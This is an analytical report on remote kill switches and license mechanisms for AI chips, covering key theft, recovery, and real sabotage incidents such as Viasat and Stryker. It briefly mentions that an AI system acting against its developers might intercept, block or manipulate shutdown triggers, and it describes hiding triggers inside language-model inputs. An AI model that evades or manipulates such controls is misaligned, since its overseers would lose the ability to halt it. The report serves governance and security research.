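*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that malicious actors, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could manipulate a remote-disable mechanism to shut down computing infrastructure. Whether a thief could do this with a stolen key alone depends on what a chip does when it receives a valid signature, which differs between the published designs.

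### A stolen stop-command key

Under a stop-command design, a thief with the key can sign a single false order to halt every chip that trusts the key. The owners might first learn of the theft when their machines stop working.

A thief with the key still has to deliver the order to the chips. The attackers who signed malware as ASUS reached so many customers because they could also send it from the company's official update servers. A data center that blocks or filters outside messages would be harder to hit. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, note that an AI model or a hostile person may try to intercept or block a trigger from an outside authority. This is a weakness for the authority, but an owner who can block its orders can also block a thief's. The chips most exposed to a stolen halt key are therefore those whose owners cooperate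 and stay connected.

A stolen halt key is less useful for blocking a halt than for causing one. Signing more halt orders cannot cancel a genuine one, and anyone who controls the chip's network connection can block the order without a key by cutting the connection. A practical system would probably also need a signed order to resume work, so that the authority could undo its mistakes. If the same key signs both orders, the thief can halt an honest owner's chips and also restart chips that the authority has halted.

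The damage also depends on what the chip does when it accepts the order. Ma and Forzani object to full shutdown because it stops harmless work along with dangerous work and creates a "single point of failure," a phrase Nvidia also used in its statement against kill switches. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question, but Ma and Forzani propose a hardware control of their own, so their agreement carries some weight.

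Ma and Forzani's alternative is to slow the chip down by restricting its memory system, for example by giving it less cache, the fast memory close to its computing units. In simulations of Nvidia's A100, a data-center processor, cutting one such resource to an eighth slowed typical language-model calculations by up to 80 percent. A thief with the key to such a system could still make a chip far less useful for AI. But Ma and Forzani report little impact on the rest of the chip, so a hospital or weather service using the same machines for other work might lose less than in a full shutdown.

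### The Princeton design and its shared secret

The most concrete stop-command design comes from a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote the circuit in a hardware description language and verified it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte trigger, which the chip checks before disabling or slowing its computing units. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a millionth of a second at the H100's speed.

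Forzani's chip stores a secret key instead of a public one, and the monitor uses the same key to create the trigger. As with the seeds in RSA's login tokens, a thief can steal the key from the authority or copy it by taking a chip apart, and then create valid triggers.

How much a thief gains from one chip depends on how the manufacturer distributes the secrets. If every chip holds the same secret, extracting it from one gives control over all of them. AMD made this kind of mistake with the key it put in every Zen processor. If each chip has its own secret, a laboratory attack gives control over only the chip attacked, but the authority must keep a list of all the secrets, and a thief who copies the list controls the whole fleet. Petrie's main design avoids the first problem because its chips check signatures with a public key and so contain nothing worth extracting.

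The trigger works as a toggle, so the same kind of message that halts a chip can also restart it. A thief with the secret could therefore cause a false halt or undo a genuine one. A counter on the chip prevents anyone from recording a trigger and reusing it, but it doesn't protect against someone who can create new ones.

Forzani also tried to solve the delivery problem by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences, encoded in the numbers a language model uses to represent their meaning. The chip recovers the trigger while it runs the model, so the authority would not need a separate connection to the chip. The method is still weak, because statistical analysis can pick out the sentences that carry a trigger and the decoding step looks different from normal use. A perfected version would make it much harder to cut a chip off from the authority. It would also help a thief, because any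 machine that processed text from outside could receive a forged trigger, even if its owner had blocked ordinary control messages.

### A stolen license key

Under a license design, a thief could sign new licenses to keep chips running when the authority wants to halt them. In his 2025 paper on off-switches built into the silicon, Petrie lists this as "authorization key theft" and says that the thief could generate unlimited licenses and "completely bypass the off-switch mechanism". Honest owners would normally not be harmed, because an extra license does not stop a chip. The theft would benefit people the authority would refuse a license, such as smugglers' customers.

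A stolen key becomes a greater threat as the chip itself becomes harder to attack, because attackers have more reason to want it. The main adversary in Petrie's 2025 paper is a secret project with a billion-dollar budget that wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips. The thousands of security blocks on each chip would make physical tampering slow and delicate, but a stolen key would unlock all the chips at once without anyone opening a package.

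Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, considered a leaked regulator's key for his earlier firmware design and reached the same conclusion about forged licenses. Both papers suggest requiring several parties to sign. But the two designs would react differently to an intruder who briefly gets into the authority's signing system and cannot copy the key out of its hardware security module.

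In the 2024 firmware design, a license's contents don't depend on when it is used, so the authority can sign licenses far in advance. An intruder could do the same, and those licenses would remain valid long after the authority had locked the intruder out. Petrie worried about a milder version of this problem, in which owners save up genuine licenses to keep their chips running after the regulator stops issuing new ones. He proposed that the regulator grant new licenses only after chips report which ones they have used.

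In the 2025 silicon design, each license must match a fresh random number from a security block, so the intruder cannot prepare licenses for numbers that the blocks have not yet generated. Once the authority regains control of its signing system, the intruder can forge no more licenses, and the chips that relied on them stop when their allowance runs out. The hardware security module therefore limits the damage, as long as the key never leaves it.

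For this protection, the 2025 design requires the authority to keep its key available for signing all the time, which gives intruders more opportunities to misuse the signing system. To calculate the chance of a repeated random number, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licenses a day for every block. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With the 2024 design, a regulator could sign a month's licenses in one session and then lock the key in a safe.

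A stolen license key could also cause a false halt. A chip of the 2024 design accepts a license only if its number is higher than the last one. If it accepted a forged license with an enormous number, it would reject all the genuine ones that followed and stop when the forged license ran out. This follows from the published rules, and a limit on how far the number may jump would prevent it. The thief would also need a way to get the license onto somebody else's chip, perhaps through the manufacturer's servers, which Petrie suggests using for distribution. His main 2025 design does not have this weakness because it compares random numbers and keeps no count.

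### Destroying the key or cutting the channel

Under a license design, someone who wants to stop other people's chips has to keep licenses from reaching them. Petrie's 2025 paper describes two ways an attacker could do this, by cutting the connection between the chips and the authority or by destroying every copy of the key. He writes that destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips.

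Destroying a key is harder than stealing it, because a saboteur has to find every copy and a thief needs only one. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which makes the key harder to destroy but also gives thieves more places to look.

In the most dangerous attack, an intruder would copy the key and then destroy every other copy, becoming the only person able to issue licenses. They could then control the whole fleet, issuing licenses to whomever they chose and letting the rest expire. Ransomware groups already do something similar when they copy a company's files and then lock the originals. If the key were kept in a well-designed hardware security module, the attacker might be able to destroy it but would have trouble copying it.

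An attacker could cut the connection without knowing any secrets, and a network failure would have the same effect. Petrie suggests satellite links or couriers as a fallback, and these would not have to carry much data. He estimates that a chip would need to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each renewal, so the requests from 100,000 chips would take up about one gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. The hard part would be organizing couriers for many sites at once, and some secure sites might not want to let any data out.

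A power failure would make an interruption worse. A chip of the 2025 design loses its allowance when it switches off, so if it restarts during the interruption, it cannot work until somebody delivers a new license. In the 2024 design, a restart wastes only the rest of the current license, and the chip can then use the next one in its memory, if the owner has stored any.

The license design also protects honest owners only if the chips check licenses correctly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider chips that would enforce international agreements through a "guarantee processor", a security component that monitors the AI chip. They think rival blocs might be able to build the protective casing for each other's chips, but probably not the processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the license mechanism and use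 it to restrict the other's chips. A bloc that did this could stop the chips without stealing a key.

### A stolen firmware key

A thief with the firmware key could cause both kinds of halt in the 2024 design, because the license check is part of the firmware. Petrie points out that an attacker could do the same without stealing the key, by persuading an employee to insert a backdoor or create a modified version, so keeping the key in a tamper-resistant device would not be enough.

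A forged firmware release is more convenient than forged licenses for blocking a halt. The thief has to forge a new license for each chip every time the old one expires, but firmware without the license check has to be installed only once. One release could work on every chip of the same model. The thief could also publish the file without revealing the key, and smugglers would gladly install it.

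A false halt takes more work, because the victims have to install the forged firmware too. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the security modules in cars, warns that a compromised signing key can lead to the "large-scale deployment of malicious but validly signed firmware", since modern cars receive updates routinely. But data-center operators usually decide when to update their AI chips, so a thief would probably need access to their servers or to the place where they download updates.

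Forged firmware could also leave damage that outlasts the attack. If it can set the fuses that record the lowest acceptable firmware version, it could raise that minimum above every genuine release, and the chip would then reject the manufacturer's repairs. This depends on which component controls the fuses. A manufacturer could give that job to a separate security chip that limits each increase.

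Some proposals include a way to destroy the chip on purpose. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an enclosure that permanently disables an AI chip if it detects physical tampering, so that the owner cannot break an agreement by removing the control. They want false alarms to be rare. In their design, the guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the designated parties had approved it. If a thief could get around that requirement and change the rules for detecting tampering, the enclosures might permanently disable healthy chips.

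A thief with the firmware key could do less if the license check were built into silicon. The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design treat everything outside them as untrusted and check each license against a public key in their own circuits. Forged firmware cannot switch this check off, so the thief could not use it to block a halt. The thief could still use it to cause a halt, because firmware would probably carry the random numbers out of the chip and the licenses back in, and the blocks would run out of allowance if it stopped.

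### What the theft would do to one fleet

A hypothetical example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose 100,000 chips trust a single halt key, and the authority can reach 90 percent of them with a stop order. Under the license design, each license lasts seven days, and renewal dates are spread evenly over the week.

A stolen stop key lets a thief halt 90,000 chips as soon as they can deliver the order, but a stolen license key doesn't let them halt any. If something cuts the license channel for the whole fleet, licenses expire on about 14,300 chips a day, one seventh of the total, and all 100,000 have stopped by the end of the week. The last row of the table assumes each chip has one spare license, which the 2024 design allows.

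| Event | Chips stopped after 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief sends a stop order | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Thief issues forged licenses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| License channel cut | 14,300 | 42,900 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| License channel cut, one spare license per chip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42,900 |

Cutting the channel for a week does more damage than a stop order, because it also affects chips that no order could reach. But it gives the authority time to respond, whereas a forged stop order would give owners no warning. If engineers restored the channel after two days, about 28,600 chips would have stopped and the other 71,400 would have worked without interruption.

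Power failures would speed up the damage under the 2025 design. If a data center with 20,000 of these chips lost power on the first day of the outage, all of them would stop. About 11,400 of the remaining 80,000 would reach their renewal date that day, so about 31,400 chips would stop instead of 14,300.

If the stolen halt key could only slow chips by 80 percent instead of stopping them, the thief would still remove as much AI computing power as 72,000 working chips provide. Petrie's proposal to use different keys for different batches would reduce the harm more directly, because no single key would cover the whole fleet.

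The figures for a cut channel also apply if the authority itself halts the entire fleet by withholding licenses. Only 14,300 chips would stop on the first day, and with one spare license per chip, none would stop for a week. Each extra day of protection for honest owners during an outage also delays a genuine halt by a day. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, leave open how much work each license should permit, noting that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals.

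A stolen license key would matter when the authority tried to stop the fleet. Suppose the owners of 5,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 had a supply of licenses forged with the key. A week after the authority stopped issuing genuine licenses, the other 95,000 chips would be idle and those 5,000 would still be running. Until then, the authority and the honest owners might not have noticed anything wrong.

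### Recovering from a stolen stop key

Owners would quickly notice a false halt and would want to help repair it. They could first disconnect their chips from the channel that carries stop orders. The authority would then generate a new key pair, and the manufacturer would release firmware containing the new public key and raise the minimum version so that nobody could roll back to the old firmware.

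The authority would have to replace the key before restarting the chips, or the thief could halt them again. The chips would need to accept that firmware update while halted, so designers would have to make sure that a stop order shuts down the computing units but leaves the update mechanism working. Microsoft took almost three weeks to deal with its stolen login key, although it controlled every mail server that checked the forged tokens. Replacing a key on 90,000 chips with many different owners would probably take at least as long.

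A shared secret is harder to replace than a public key. The authority could publish a new public key openly, but it would have to send Forzani's chips a new secret without the thief reading it, and it could not safely encrypt the message with the old one. The manufacturer would need another key on the chip or physical access to the machine. RSA solved the same problem by sending customers new tokens. If each chip had its own secret and only a few had leaked, the authority could replace those few.

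### Recovering from a stolen license key

The 2024 firmware design puts the regulator's public key in the firmware file, so the manufacturer can change it with an update. The regulator would have to sign licenses with both the old and new keys for a while, because chips without the update would otherwise run out of licenses and stop.

Honest owners would install an update that rejects the stolen key, but owners using forged licenses would have reason to refuse it. Their chips would keep the old firmware, which would still accept the key. The authority could therefore regain control of the honest owners' chips but permanently lose control of the others. Raising the minimum firmware version would not help, because the new minimum takes effect only on chips that install the update.

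Aarne and Petrie propose a partial answer for chips with updateable rules, which is to make each update expire after a limited time. The chip would then need a new update, which could contain a different key. A thief who had only the license key could not extend the old update.

The authority would also have to find out about the theft first. Petrie's 2024 design would have chips produce signed reports of the licenses they have used. The authority could compare these reports with its own records and notice a license it had never issued. This would work for chips whose owners send in reports, but a smuggler would not send any.

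The 2025 design gives the authority no way to replace the key on existing chips. Petrie puts the public key into Mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes when it makes the chip. He prefers this to fuses, which are programmed after manufacturing, because it reduces the risk that someone sets the wrong key by accident or on purpose. O'Gara and colleagues also describe storing the license provider's public key in memory that cannot be modified, so that chips can recognize counterfeit licenses. Neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can replace the key on such a chip. If the signing key leaks, the chip will accept the thief's licenses for as long as the chip works.

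The authority could not simply stop using the stolen key. Honest owners' chips would need licenses signed with it, so withdrawing it would shut them down while the thief's customers carried on. The sensible choice would be to keep signing with it, even though a criminal or a foreign government also had it. Honest owners would see no change from day to day. The off-switch would still stop anyone without access to forged licenses, but it would no longer stop the people the authority was most worried about. MSI was in a similar position when it had to keep signing updates for its older machines with keys that anyone could download.

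The only complete remedy would be to make new chips with a different key and wait for the old ones to become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new security feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older hardware in the most advanced AI development. Adding the feature to all the leading chips would take one to four years, and the previous generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose its usefulness. Changing a key should take less engineering than designing a feature, so the first step could be shorter. The second depends on how fast AI companies buy new chips, and Petrie and Aarne expect it to take longer if growth in those purchases slows.

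Petrie's paper allows for more than one public key on a chip. If the original key were lost or destroyed, the authority could switch to a spare. Spare keys alone would not be enough if a key were stolen, because the chip would still accept the stolen key. The chip would also need a fuse or some other lasting record that the stolen key is no longer valid, which would bring back some of the risk of tampering and error that hardwiring was meant to remove.

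Petrie also suggests building several types of security block into the same chip, which would make replacement less urgent. Some would use different signature schemes, some would use secret keys stored in fuses, and some would use no cryptography and simply compare parts of a long random number that the authority also knows. The chip calculates correctly only if all these parts work, so a thief with one of the authority's secrets could not unlock it. But losing any one of these secrets could also stop the chip, so a saboteur would have more targets.

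Without such spares, if a hardwired design's key were destroyed, every chip would stop permanently when its allowance ran out. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could restore the chips by releasing an update with a new regulator's key. The hardwired 2025 design is much stronger than the 2024 firmware design against someone with a laboratory and many smuggled chips, but it recovers much less easily from a disaster at the authority.

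### Recovering from a stolen firmware key

The outcome of a theft depends on how high the stolen key stood in the manufacturer's hierarchy. *Automotive HSMs* describes the usual arrangement in cars, in which a root key authorizes intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. If a thief takes an intermediate key, the manufacturer can use the root key to authorize a new one and make chips reject the old one. The H100's support for key revocation suggests that Nvidia could do something similar, although owners would have to install the revocation update before the thief's own update reached them.

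If the thief has the root key, there is no higher key. According to Ansari, the H100's chain of trust begins with keys that Nvidia fuses into the processor at manufacture. Unless the manufacturer had included a spare key and stored its secret half somewhere else, the manufacturer would be in the same position as MSI after the Boot Guard leak. Even with a spare, any chip on which forged firmware had already set the wrong fuses would need replacing.

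Updating the chips would also not remove forged firmware from machines whose owners wanted it. As with forged licenses, a manufacturer can repair only the chips of owners who were attacked.

### Pulling the plug

When the authority's orders no longer work, it can still try to cut the electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes disconnecting a data center from its main and backup power, which inspectors could confirm by measuring its power draw or possibly by taking thermal images. This would also shut down every other service in the building, so the report recommends keeping important non-AI computers elsewhere. Alternatively, operators could unplug only the AI chips, and cameras or visitors could check that they had done so.

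Disconnecting a building does not depend on any key, so a thief could not use a forged signature to prevent it. For a known data center in a cooperating country, a blocked halt would cause delay and expense, but the authority could still enforce its decision. Disconnection does not help with smuggled chips, because someone has to know which building to disconnect.

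## Have attackers used remote-control authority to disable machines before?

Since 2010, attackers have repeatedly gained access to legitimate means of remote control and used them to stop machines, and governments have blamed foreign states for the most damaging attacks. These cases are better evidence than thefts of vendor keys on whether anyone would use a halt key to switch off other people's chips. Thieves mostly used vendor keys to spy, demand money or disguise malware. Even Stuxnet's creators, who set out to destroy machines, used their stolen driver certificates only to get the worm past Windows.

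### Viasat's satellite modems

Viasat, an American company, sells internet access in Europe through the KA-SAT satellite. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of Viasat customers' modems went offline and did not reconnect. The main first-hand account is Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published five weeks later.

A satellite operator manages the modems in its customers' homes by sending them commands from a management network. The attackers entered that network through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from outside. They moved from there to the section staff used to run the service, then sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote flash memory data that the modems needed to get online.

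A second attack was under way at the same time. Shortly after 3:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other customers to stay connected. Whenever engineers forced some of these modems offline, others began sending the traffic instead. Around 4:15, while engineers were still dealing with the flood, modems across much of Europe began going offline in large numbers, and most of the damage was done within about 45 minutes. Viasat did not say whether the attackers meant the flood as a distraction.

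The attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network disabled most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine. It affected several thousand customers there and tens of thousands in the rest of Europe. If Ukraine was the target, most of the victims were bystanders on the same network. Viasat believed the attackers meant to interrupt service, and found no evidence that they had touched customers' data. The British, EU and US governments attributed the attack to Russia, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*.

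The network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days, but the modems took much longer to restore. Some could still receive a repair over the air. The others needed a factory reset, and Viasat decided that sending out new modems was quicker. It had shipped nearly 30,000 to distributors by March 30. The attackers kept trying for many weeks to knock customers offline, according to the summary of Viasat's DEF CON talk, *Defending KA-SAT*.

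Reversemode's *Viasat incident* (2022) independently confirmed the damage to the modems by comparing the memory of an attacked modem with that of a working one. The attacked modem's memory had been overwritten with a destructive pattern. It is less clear how the commands did this. Viasat's overview mentions only management commands, but the talk summary refers to malware on the modems. BTW Media reports that the security company SentinelOne analyzed AcidRain, a program that erases modems, and that Viasat considered it consistent with the attack. These accounts are compatible if the commands told the modems to run AcidRain.

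Either way, the attackers did not need to forge a firmware release. Viasat found no tampering with its firmware files and no evidence that the attackers had used its normal update process.

### Stryker's laptops and phones

On March 11, 2026, attackers used Microsoft Intune to erase computers and phones belonging to Stryker, a large American maker of medical equipment. Stryker managed those devices with Intune, which lets an employer install software on staff laptops and phones, enforce security settings, and wipe lost devices. In a letter dated March 16, Stryker (2026) confirmed that the attacker had used Intune this way, which left laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable.

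Stryker has not explained how the attackers got permission to do this. SOCRadar, a security company, relays reports that they took over an administrator's account and used it to create a Global Administrator account, which has the widest powers in Microsoft's system. It also repeats a claim that they wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC. That number comes from one unnamed source quoted by the news site BleepingComputer, and Stryker has not confirmed it. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) put the total at tens of thousands, while Cybersecurity Dive reported thousands.

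Stryker at first said it had found no malware. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this on March 23, after investigators discovered that the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands that hid the intruder's activity. The file could not spread to other machines. The wipe commands still went through Intune, so the laptops and phones processed them as commands from their owner.

The attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker's medical devices kept working because they did not depend on the company's internal network, but shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed custom-made implants. Stryker told investors that all its factories were fully operational as of the week of April 1, three weeks after the attack. By April 9 its ordering and distribution systems were also working again, according to Stryker's *Form 8-K/A* (2026),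 a notice to investors. The company expected a material effect on its first-quarter results but not on its forecast for the year.

The attackers seem to have wanted to cause damage rather than make money. Stryker said it was not a ransomware attack. According to the Justice Department, a group calling itself Handala Hack claimed responsibility and described the attack as retaliation for cyberattacks on Iran's allies. The department said that Iran's intelligence ministry controlled the group's websites. The United States and Iran had been in open conflict since February 28. The department referred to the victim only as an American medical technology company, but Cybersecurity Dive noted that the details match Stryker. Handala's explanation is propaganda, so it's better evidence of what the group wanted people to believe than of why it chose this company.

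A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged American organizations to require a second administrator's approval before anyone could wipe devices. If a single stolen account was enough to erase Stryker's devices, that rule would have forced the attackers to steal a second one.

### Insiders

An employee may already have the kind of authority that an outsider would have to break in to get. In 2010 a car dealer in Austin, Texas, fitted cars that it sold on credit with a device that could disable the ignition or sound the horn if the buyer fell behind on payments. According to press reports that March, based on the police investigation, more than 100 customers found that their cars would not start or their horns would not stop. Police arrested a man whom the dealer had recently laid off, and the suspected motive was revenge. The dealer had closed his account, but he had allegedly logged in with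 a colleague's. The trouble lasted about five days, until the dealer reset its employees' passwords.

The Texas car case is the closest small-scale match to a halt key. The dealer installed switches in the cars to enforce its contracts, much as a government might install them in chips to enforce export rules, and someone else used them against customers who had done nothing wrong. The switches were not designed to stop moving cars, so the attack inconvenienced people but caused no crashes. Customers and the dealer took some time to recognize the sabotage, since a car that won't start usually has an ordinary fault.

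In a more recent insider case, an engineer at Messer North America, an industrial gas supplier, locked administrators out of the company's New Jersey network in 2023 and demanded $750,000 (Topping, 2026, *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*). According to court records, he planned to target thousands of computers. He was sentenced to 32 months in prison.

### Polish trains and French freezers

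Attackers stopped Polish trains in August 2023 without needing to steal anything. Poland's railways use a "radio-stop" signal, which makes any train that receives it apply its emergency brake. The signal is a pattern of tones with no signature, password or other proof of who sent it. ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs* cites a Wired report that anyone could send it with $30 of equipment after watching a short video.

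The disruption began late on Friday, August 25, when a false signal stopped more than 20 trains around Szczecin, in northwestern Poland. Traffic resumed about two and a half hours later, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. On Sunday, false signals stopped five passenger trains and a freight train near Białystok, on the other side of the country (count from RailTarget's *Train Stops in Poland Raise Security Concerns; Police Officer Among Those Arrested*). On Tuesday, false signals stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions, and the trains then continued with slight delays, according to The Sun Daily's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains* (2023).

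Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, and accused them of sending the signal three times that Sunday morning. One was reportedly a serving police officer. A court ordered them held for three months. TWIAR, an amateur radio news service, reports that investigators found ham radio equipment at one man's home. The arrests did not end the stoppages. Another false signal went out in the southwest two hours later, and a Polish security official told the broadcaster TVN24 that this might point to "a wider and coordinated practice" (TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages*).

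The motive remains disputed. Some of the broadcasts included the Russian national anthem, and Poland's railways carry most of the West's military aid to Ukraine. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* reports that the same official said the sabotage was allegedly in support of Russia. But a leading Polish cybersecurity website described it as most likely a prank, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Because the stop signal was so easy to send, copycats are also plausible, and the motive could have differed between incidents.

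Railways sensibly left the signal open so that any driver or dispatcher who sees danger can stop every nearby train at once. A check that occasionally rejected a genuine warning could kill people. Trains stopped by mistake can usually set off again within minutes or hours, so railways could tolerate some false halts. A halted AI chip poses no comparable danger, but a false halt costs much more if the owner can't restart the chip for weeks.

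In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 shops in France and raised the temperature overnight. MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that the attack spoiled millions of dollars' worth of food. These attackers did not steal any remote-control authority either. The controllers, made by the Danish company Danfoss, were directly reachable from the internet and mostly ran outdated firmware with known flaws, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the security company Sekoia.

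The attackers also changed the alarm thresholds so that maintenance staff would not notice the rising temperatures for hours. The first wave began on October 11, and by the following afternoon about half of the exposed French systems had gone offline. A second wave hit shops in about a dozen European countries on the night of November 1. That night attackers also reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service, but staff noticed in time to prevent serious harm.

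France blamed a unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The French cybersecurity agency cited the attackers' infrastructure, a connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi. The Farsi traces would be easy to fake, and some Iranian media dismissed the accusation as baseless, according to TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking*. France's foreign minister called it the first cyber campaign on French territory carried out purely for sabotage. If France's attribution is correct, a state has used remote control to damage hundreds of ordinary businesses in a country far from any battlefield.

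### How these cases differ from a stolen halt key

| Case | What the attacker misused | How they got it | Machines disabled | Time to recover | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas cars, 2010 | Dealer's ignition cut-off | A colleague's login | Over 100 | About five days | Revenge |
| Viasat, 2022 | Modem management commands | Misconfigured VPN appliance | Tens of thousands | Network in days, modems in weeks | War |
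| Polish trains, 2023 | Emergency stop signal | Cheap radio equipment | Over 50 trains in the reported incidents | Minutes to hours | Disputed |
| Stryker, 2026 | Device-wiping service | Probably a stolen administrator account | Thousands to 80,000 | About three weeks | Retaliation, by the group's own account |
| French freezers, 2026 | Refrigeration controls | Exposed and outdated controllers | About 700 shops | Unclear | Sabotage |

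No account of these attacks mentions a stolen vendor signing key. In Texas, at Viasat and apparently at Stryker, the attackers sent commands from systems the machines already trusted. A hardware security module would not have helped much against these attacks. An authority with a halt key would therefore have to protect the people and computers that can request a signature as carefully as the key itself.

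Stealing the halt key would still give an attacker more lasting access than these intruders had. The Texas dealer ended the attack by resetting passwords, and Stryker removed the intruder from its network, but neither measure would invalidate a copied key.

These recovery times are at best a rough guide to how long disabled AI chips would take to restore. Viasat's attackers overwrote memory and Stryker's erased whole devices, so staff had to rebuild or replace the machines. A chip that had only stopped computing would lose much less. But Viasat could ship a new modem to anyone who needed one, while nobody keeps tens of thousands of spare AI chips for such an emergency.

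All of these were also false halts triggered by a stop command. None worked by withholding a license, and none involved blocking a legitimate halt. The best evidence on blocked halts is still the market for bypasses of Nvidia's mining limiter.

The record of shutdowns is probably more complete than the record of key thefts, because people notice when their machines stop, though they may not know why. In August 2026, food spoiled at shops on American military bases after refrigerators warmed up overnight, and the Pentagon has not said whether that was a cyberattack, according to MTPR. Both records leave out intruders who had access but didn't use it, so we can't estimate from them how often people with this kind of access use it.

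None of the deliberate attacks shows how far an attack through a manufacturer's own remote-control channel could reach. An Intune administrator at Stryker could wipe only Stryker's devices, and Viasat's attackers could reach only one part of one network. A halt key for a popular AI chip might stop chips at thousands of companies.

The closest measure of that reach comes from an accident at CrowdStrike, an American security company that sends frequent updates to software running deep inside its customers' Windows computers. On July 19, 2024, it sent a faulty update that made those computers crash, then crash again when they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines, roughly a hundred times the highest figure reported for Stryker. Most of the affected computers crashed before they could download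 the correction, so technicians often had to delete the bad file from each one by hand. On July 25, CrowdStrike said that more than 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again. Its customers wanted the repair and could reach their own machines, but owners of rented or remote AI chips might have more trouble reaching theirs.

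## Would a rival use a stolen halt key?

If the official attributions are right, Russia disabled Viasat's modems on the day it invaded Ukraine, and Iran remotely spoiled food in French shops. So some states will switch off other people's machines. But unlike with those methods, a thief who used a stolen halt key would probably lose it. Nobody is publicly known to have faced the choice of whether to use such a key, so any answer has to rest on incentives and on what thieves have done with other stolen keys.

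### Why a state might use it

The best-known argument that states would sabotage each other's AI projects comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organization Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with far more capable AI than anyone else might dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of such a system might endanger everybody. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would disable the project before it got that far. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the major AI powers.

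They also set out a ladder of attacks that starts with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making processors fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and then missile strikes. A stolen stop key could serve for covert sabotage or for an open attack. Stopping every chip in a data center at once would alert the owner, but if the thief stopped only a few at a time, the owner might take them for ordinary hardware faults, at least until somebody examined the orders the chips had received.

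A halt is also milder than a missile strike, because it kills nobody directly and the owner may be able to reverse it. A government that had already decided to stop a rival's training run might well prefer a halt.

AI computing is unusually exposed to this kind of attack because few companies can make the chips and large data centers hold most of them. One stolen key could therefore halt much of the computing that the thief's target needs. The thief could wait until the loss would hurt most, such as at the start of a war or in the last weeks of an important training run.

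A halt order signed with the stolen key would also look legitimate, so operators might spend the first hours asking their own authority why it had shut them down. If the chips were in France and the halt key belonged to the US government, the French would probably complain to Washington before suspecting anyone else. A thief might want that dispute more than the shutdown. This is conjecture, but investigators of the Microsoft theft did spend ten days on the wrong explanation.

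The longer a stolen key stays valid, the longer a thief can wait to use it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of a crisis in which the thief would want to use the key. If the authority replaces the key every year, someone who steals it once has about a 10 percent chance of being able to use it in a crisis. If the key lasts ten years, the chance is about 65 percent. If the factory hardwired the public half of a stop key into the chips, as Petrie proposes for licenses, the key would stay valid for as long as the chips were in use.

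### Why it might hold back

A false halt tells the authority that someone else has its key, so the thief might get only one use out of it.

For the same reason, a stolen key makes a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM holds only if each side's readiness to sabotage the other is common knowledge. A country can reveal its missiles and still have them, but a thief who reveals that it has a halt key gives the authority a reason to cancel it, so the threat would be credible only if nobody could replace the key.

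The damage might not last long either. Developers of large AI models save copies during training, so a halted run can resume from the last copy. If restoring the chips took three weeks, the model would be finished roughly three weeks late. An outage of that length could matter a great deal in a war, if armed forces were using the chips, or in a very close race between two projects, but otherwise it would be an expensive nuisance.

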